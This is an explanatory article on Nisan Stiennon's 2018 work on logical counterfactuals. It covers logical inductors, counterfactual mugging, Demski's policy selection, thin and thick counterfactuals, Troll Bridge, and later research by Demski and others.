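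If X determines the action, Y provides no further information about it. The difference is then zero for every Y, so the two objectives are the same. All the versions that tied under the original objective still tie under the corrected one, and the correction does not help to choose between them. This is consistent with a result that Zamani and colleagues restate from their earlier work, that when the useful data determines the secret, a perfectly private release can reach the upper limit, which in this notation is I(X;Y) = H(X|A).

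Adding the predictor's forecast to X has this effect, because the forecast reveals the action in exploratory rounds. If X contains both the coin sentence and the forecast, the obvious Y and the crossed Y each score 1 bit, and the contradiction can return under the corrected objective. Adding a sentence that records the value of pick would have the same effect, because that value determines the explored action.

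The correction becomes weak even when X only nearly determines the action, because the two objectives can differ by at most H(A|X), the uncertainty about the action that remains once X is known. If the forecast is right 99% of the time about which of two actions the agent explores, H(A|X) is at most 0.08 bits. Two versions that tied under the original objective can then differ by at most 0.08 bits under the corrected one.

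Leaving too much out of X also causes errors. Without the coin sentence, the agent again values two-boxing at 501,000 whether or not there is a bonus. A good X for this problem includes the coin sentence and excludes the forecast. Both affect the payoff, but only the forecast would change if the agent acted differently. Whoever chooses X has to know this already, and it is part of what a theory of logical counterfactuals is supposed to work out.

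## The performance claim and the agent that replaced it

The performance theorem in *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* covers any payoff that a computer can efficiently calculate from the agent's action, the probabilities that earlier stages of the inductor give to each action, and sentences like the coin sentence. Stiennon claims that for every such payoff there is a logical inductor, with suitable k, ε, δ and Y for each n, that lets the agent do at least as well as any constant agent (one that always takes the same action), within a margin of error that approaches zero as n grows. Exploration costs the agent money, so ε presumably has to shrink too.

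### A belief that makes itself true

Stiennon gives only a sketch of the proof:

1. Choose a stage k that comes before the stage of the weakest predictor in the problem, so that every predictor can foresee exploration.
2. Let a_n be the best constant action, and suppose the agent takes it.
3. The agent can calculate the payoff by stage n, so it values a_n correctly. If Y is informative enough, its estimate for any other action is close to what an agent that always took that action would get.
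4. The agent therefore prefers a_n, so if the market believes that the agent will take a_n, the belief is true.
5. Add a trader with a large budget that always bids up the price of "the agent takes a_n". The trader's bets pay off, so it keeps its money and the market keeps the belief.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the trader bids up one-boxing, so the predictor expects it, the agent one-boxes, and the trader profits. Garrabrant's counterexample also relied on a rich trader, but that trader kept a false belief from being tested. At best, Stiennon's argument shows that some logical inductor works well with this agent, though others might not.

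### Testing the theorem

The coin-sentence problem is a natural test. The post doesn't make this comparison, but its payoffs give the following results, ignoring exploration:

| | X true | X false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon's agent | 1,501,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,500 |
| Always one-box | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 501,000 |

The agent beats both constant agents on average, but whenever X is false it gets 500,000 less than an agent that always one-boxes. So the theorem can hold here on average but not in every round.

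The error in the sketch is the assumption that every predictor will expect a_n. In this problem, the best constant action is two-boxing when X is true and one-boxing when X is false. Neither the predictor nor a trader at that stage can tell which action is a_n. The average still holds only because an equal gain when X is true offsets the 500,000 that the agent loses when X is false.

That doesn't happen in counterfactual mugging, a standard problem in decision theory. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid on tails. A version that fits the theorem uses the coin sentence as the coin:

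- If X is true, U_n = 10,000 × P_{n−1}(A_n = pay).
- If X is false, U_n = −100 if the agent pays and 0 if it refuses.

An agent that always pays averages 4,950. Stiennon's agent knows by stage n whether X is true, and when X is false it refuses, because paying would only cost it 100. The predictor can't tell the two cases apart, so it assigns a probability of at most about one half to the agent paying. The agent therefore receives at most about 5,000 when X is true and averages at most about 2,500 overall.

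The theorem is therefore false as stated, even on average and even with Stiennon's correction to the choice of Y. Leaving the coin out of Y wouldn't help, because the agent uses Y only for actions with a probability below δ. If the probability of paying is higher, the agent values paying at −100 and refuses. Stiennon lists winning at counterfactual mugging as a hope for future work, but the theorem would already require the agent to match an agent that always pays.

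### Choosing a policy early

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* uses counterfactual mugging to motivate the theory, which Wei Dai invented. Agents following either of the two most common decision theories refuse to pay, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked before the toss. An agent following updateless decision theory instead picks the best policy according to its prior beliefs.

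Demski's *policy selection solves most problems* (December 2017) adapts this idea to logical inductors. The agent runs the inductor for a short time, f(n), and uses its beliefs then to choose a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as input and outputs an action. In counterfactual mugging, the inductor can't yet calculate the coin's outcome at the early stage, so it expects a policy of paying to earn more than one of refusing. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a predictor that can repeat the early calculation will respond to the chosen policy, so the agent does best by choosing to one-box.

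The same method would solve the coin-sentence problem. The early stage would calculate an expected payoff of 1,000,500 for "two-box exactly when X is true", higher than that of either constant action or the reverse policy. It compares whole policies, so it accounts for how the agent's response to one value of X affects what the predictor pays under the other.

Demski nevertheless calls the method "a dirty trick" that depends on a careful choice of f. A slower-growing f handles more problems, but the agent takes longer to reach reasonable policies. Demski offers no principle for choosing f. A commenter later argues that no general principle can exist, because that would require already knowing which information to use.

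Another reader asked how policy selection differed from UDT2, a proposal in which an agent returns to an earlier state of knowledge, briefly looks for a good policy from there, and applies it to what it now knows. Demski answered that policy selection, unlike UDT2, can be defined precisely, and that f determines how much knowledge the agent ignores. Demski didn't expect policy selection to solve any problem that UDT2 would get wrong.

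Stiennon calls the February agent "much less general" than UDT2. One can think of the agent as choosing a program at stage k and running it at stage n, but it always chooses the same program, which takes the action with the highest counterfactual value. It fails at counterfactual mugging because it doesn't select a policy. Stiennon also wanted traders inside the inductor to work out Y for themselves, and didn't want to have to give the agent the best value of k.

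### An environment that rewards good counterfactuals

Stiennon returned to the problem in July 2018 with *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, which sets up a simpler test without logical inductors. The agent reports what it thinks would happen under each action, and the environment takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that report. In a small fraction of rounds, the environment explores instead.

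The agent receives a prior, which is a probability distribution over everything in the problem, including the agent's own behaviour. It also receives an observation that may reveal whether the environment is about to explore. The prior represents the inductor's early beliefs, and updating on the observation represents further reasoning. The agent's behaviour depends on the prior, and the prior must describe that behaviour correctly, so Stiennon uses a fixed-point theorem to find a consistent prior. A good agent must earn high utility and accurately predict the result of the action the environment takes, whichever consistent prior it receives.

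Two simple agents show why this is hard. One ignores the observation and conditions on each action using only the prior. This works because exploration gives every action a positive probability, but the agent loses any useful information in the observation. The other agent updates on the observation first. It may then know that no exploration will occur, so some actions have probability zero and it can't condition on them.

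A reader objected that exploration is a hack, arguing that a good decision shouldn't require random action because an agent that hasn't finished thinking is already unsure what it will do. Someone else pointed out that nearly all algorithms for multi-armed bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, rely on exploration. The reply was that a bandit algorithm explores early to gain information for later rounds, whereas exploration in a one-off decision only makes the counterfactuals well defined. Stiennon agreed that exploration was a hack but considered this a separate question from how to construct counterfactuals.

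### Thin and thick counterfactuals

On 31 July 2018, Nisan Stiennon named the ambiguity that had complicated the choice of Y. Suppose someone guesses that a coin will land heads, and it lands tails. How would it have landed if they had guessed tails? The natural answer is tails, which holds the coin fixed while the guess varies, because the guess doesn't affect the coin.

One could instead hold fixed the exclusive-or of the guess and the coin, which records whether they differ. They did differ, so if the guess had been tails, the coin would have landed heads. For a fair coin, the exclusive-or is also independent of the guess, so the joint probabilities give no reason to prefer holding the coin fixed.

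Stiennon calls both the matched and crossed versions of Y thin counterfactuals. In the most general definition, a thin counterfactual is any extra variable that is independent of the action and, together with the action, reproduces the right probabilities for everything else. A thick counterfactual adds a standard for deciding which thin one is right. Judea Pearl's theory of causation provides such a standard for physical events, but Stiennon wrote that nobody had yet formalized one for logical uncertainty.

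Stiennon's February correction, which selects the Y that reveals the most about X, can be read as an attempt at such a standard. If X is the coin and both guesses are equally likely, the rule correctly holds the coin fixed. But if X is the exclusive-or, it holds the exclusive-or fixed and gives the silly answer.

One reader suggested ranking sentences by simplicity and holding the simpler one fixed, but conceded that the ranking would be partly arbitrary. If one treats the guess and the exclusive-or as basic, the coin becomes the compound variable. Another reader questioned the example because speaking before the toss might physically affect how the coin lands. Stiennon agreed that the guess should have come after the toss.

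### How the replacement agent works

Stiennon published the replacement in September 2018. It lets the agent choose a thin counterfactual for itself by asking which one would earn it the most. The environment is a more specific version of the July one:

- The environment picks a hidden state S at random. It separately decides whether to explore, which it does with probability ε, and if so which action to take.
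- The agent's observation O encodes the hidden state and the exploration decision through a secret one-to-one code.
- The agent reports a value for each action. The environment takes the action with the highest value unless it is exploring.
- The payoff depends only on the action and the hidden state.

The agent and its prior refer to each other, so Stiennon assumes that both can use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases. The oracle lets the agent calculate expected values and find the best option even when the calculation depends on the agent's own behaviour.

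The agent doesn't know the secret code, but it knows from the prior which observations go with exploration. It considers every code that fits this information. Each possible code is a thin counterfactual, because it determines which hidden state the agent holds fixed while the action varies. To value an action under a given code, the agent decodes its observation to get a hidden state. It then remembers the state but forgets the observation, which would reveal that no exploration is taking place. Finally, it conditions on the action, which still has a positive probability because the environment might have explored it in that state.

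The agent repeats this for every possible observation and works out the expected utility, under the prior, of using each code to make its decisions. It adopts the code with the highest expected utility. In February, the agent's builder had to supply Y. Now the hidden state serves as Y, and the agent chooses how to interpret it.

If a wrong code makes a bad action look excellent, the agent will take that action, and the results will count against the code. Suppose there are two actions and ε is 1%. If the agent always takes one action in some state when it isn't exploring, about 99.5% of the weight in the estimate for that action comes from ordinary rounds, and only 0.5% comes from exploratory rounds that the wrong code may have mixed up. A wrong code can therefore seriously mislead the agent only about actions it rarely takes.

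Stiennon's first theorem bounds the error in the agent's estimate for the action it takes. In rounds without exploration, the error is less than 4√ε times the maximum utility, with probability at least 1 − √ε. If ε is 0.0001, the error is below 4% of the maximum with probability at least 99%. If ε is 0.01, the theorem guarantees only an error below 40%, with probability at least 90%. It doesn't bound the error for actions the agent doesn't take.

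The second theorem states that in every round without exploration, the agent does as well as one that knew the hidden state and took the best action for it. The proof has a small gap because it treats the agent's estimate for its chosen action as exact, while the first theorem allows an error. The argument still shows that any shortfall from the best possible utility vanishes as ε approaches zero.

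The result covers fewer problems than the February theorem was meant to. Agent Simulates Predictor fits the new environment if the predictor can foresee the action, because the payoff then depends on the action alone. The coin-sentence problem doesn't fit, because its predictor pays according to how the agent behaves across both values of X, and the payoff in the new environment can depend only on what happens in the current round.

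### Troll Bridge and other limits

Troll Bridge is one of several problems that Stiennon says the new agent can't solve. In it, an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses in order to explore. The September environment can't represent this problem, because its payoff doesn't depend on why the agent acted. Stiennon expects that in a modified environment the agent would avoid crossing. If it normally stays away, its only evidence about crossing comes from exploration, and the bridge blows up whenever it explores by crossing.

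Demski believes that policy selection fails here too, for a reason beyond bad experience. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only to explore, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing is bad, crossing is bad. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove this conditional can also prove that crossing is bad, so it stays away. If the early stage runs for less time, the agent only finds this proof later.

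A commenter on *policy selection solves most problems* doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the money wanted to cross. Demski replied that if the inductor becomes certain of whatever it proves, the proof would wipe that trader out, but he agreed that the argument needed more careful checking. Stiennon suggested exploring at every stage of a logical inductor, so that if the troll punished exploration at one stage, exploration at the previous stage would still succeed, but he hadn't worked out the details.

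The new agent also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, which Stiennon calls bad. Stiennon also did not know how the agent would do in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, because representing that game would require a more general kind of thin counterfactual.

The replacement agent also has no version for logical inductors, the setting where the original problem arose. Stiennon imagined a market where traders would need a licence to bet on a thin counterfactual. The licence would forbid them to learn the price of the action in question, so their bets couldn't depend on whether the agent was going to take it.

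### Reception and later work

The posts attracted little discussion. Nisan Stiennon's LessWrong page shows one comment on the February post, Stiennon's own correction. The July environment drew 6 comments and the post on thick and thin counterfactuals drew 11, but the replacement drew none. Shah (2018) listed the replacement by title in *Alignment Newsletter #23*, without the summary and opinion given for many other entries. Stiennon's later posts are mostly about other subjects, including game theory.

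Others kept working on logical counterfactuals. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* tries to copy the method that works for physical causes, using a graph whose nodes are sentences and whose links are inferences. According to its introduction, the approach is "not workable as is". One difficulty is that an inference can need several premises, and the same sentence can follow from different sets of premises.

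Demski came to doubt that there was a single correct standard for counterfactuals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's newsletter reported that Demski considered the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics (MIRI, 2021). Demski compares counterfactuals to probabilities. Probability theory requires people's beliefs to be consistent with each other, but it doesn't determine what they should believe about each question. Demski thinks a theory of counterfactuals should likewise identify the constraints that rational counterfactuals must meet.

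Demski's main proposed constraint is that an agent's counterfactual estimates should match its conditional probabilities in situations that really arise. Otherwise, someone could offer the agent a set of bets that it would accept and be sure to lose money on. The estimates and probabilities could still differ within a hypothetical argument, which might let the agent cross the troll's bridge. But Demski hadn't constructed an agent that worked this way, and MIRI pointed readers to Alex Mennen's critique of one of the core arguments. Even if the proposal succeeded, it wouldn't solve counterfactual mugging, which Demski treats as a separate problem about updatelessness.

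Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) address that separate problem in *Understanding Trust*. They study several versions of updateless decision theory and sketch conditions under which an agent would keep its own way of making decisions over time. Their work bears on whether an agent would stick to a policy it had chosen early, but it doesn't provide the thick counterfactual Stiennon was looking for.
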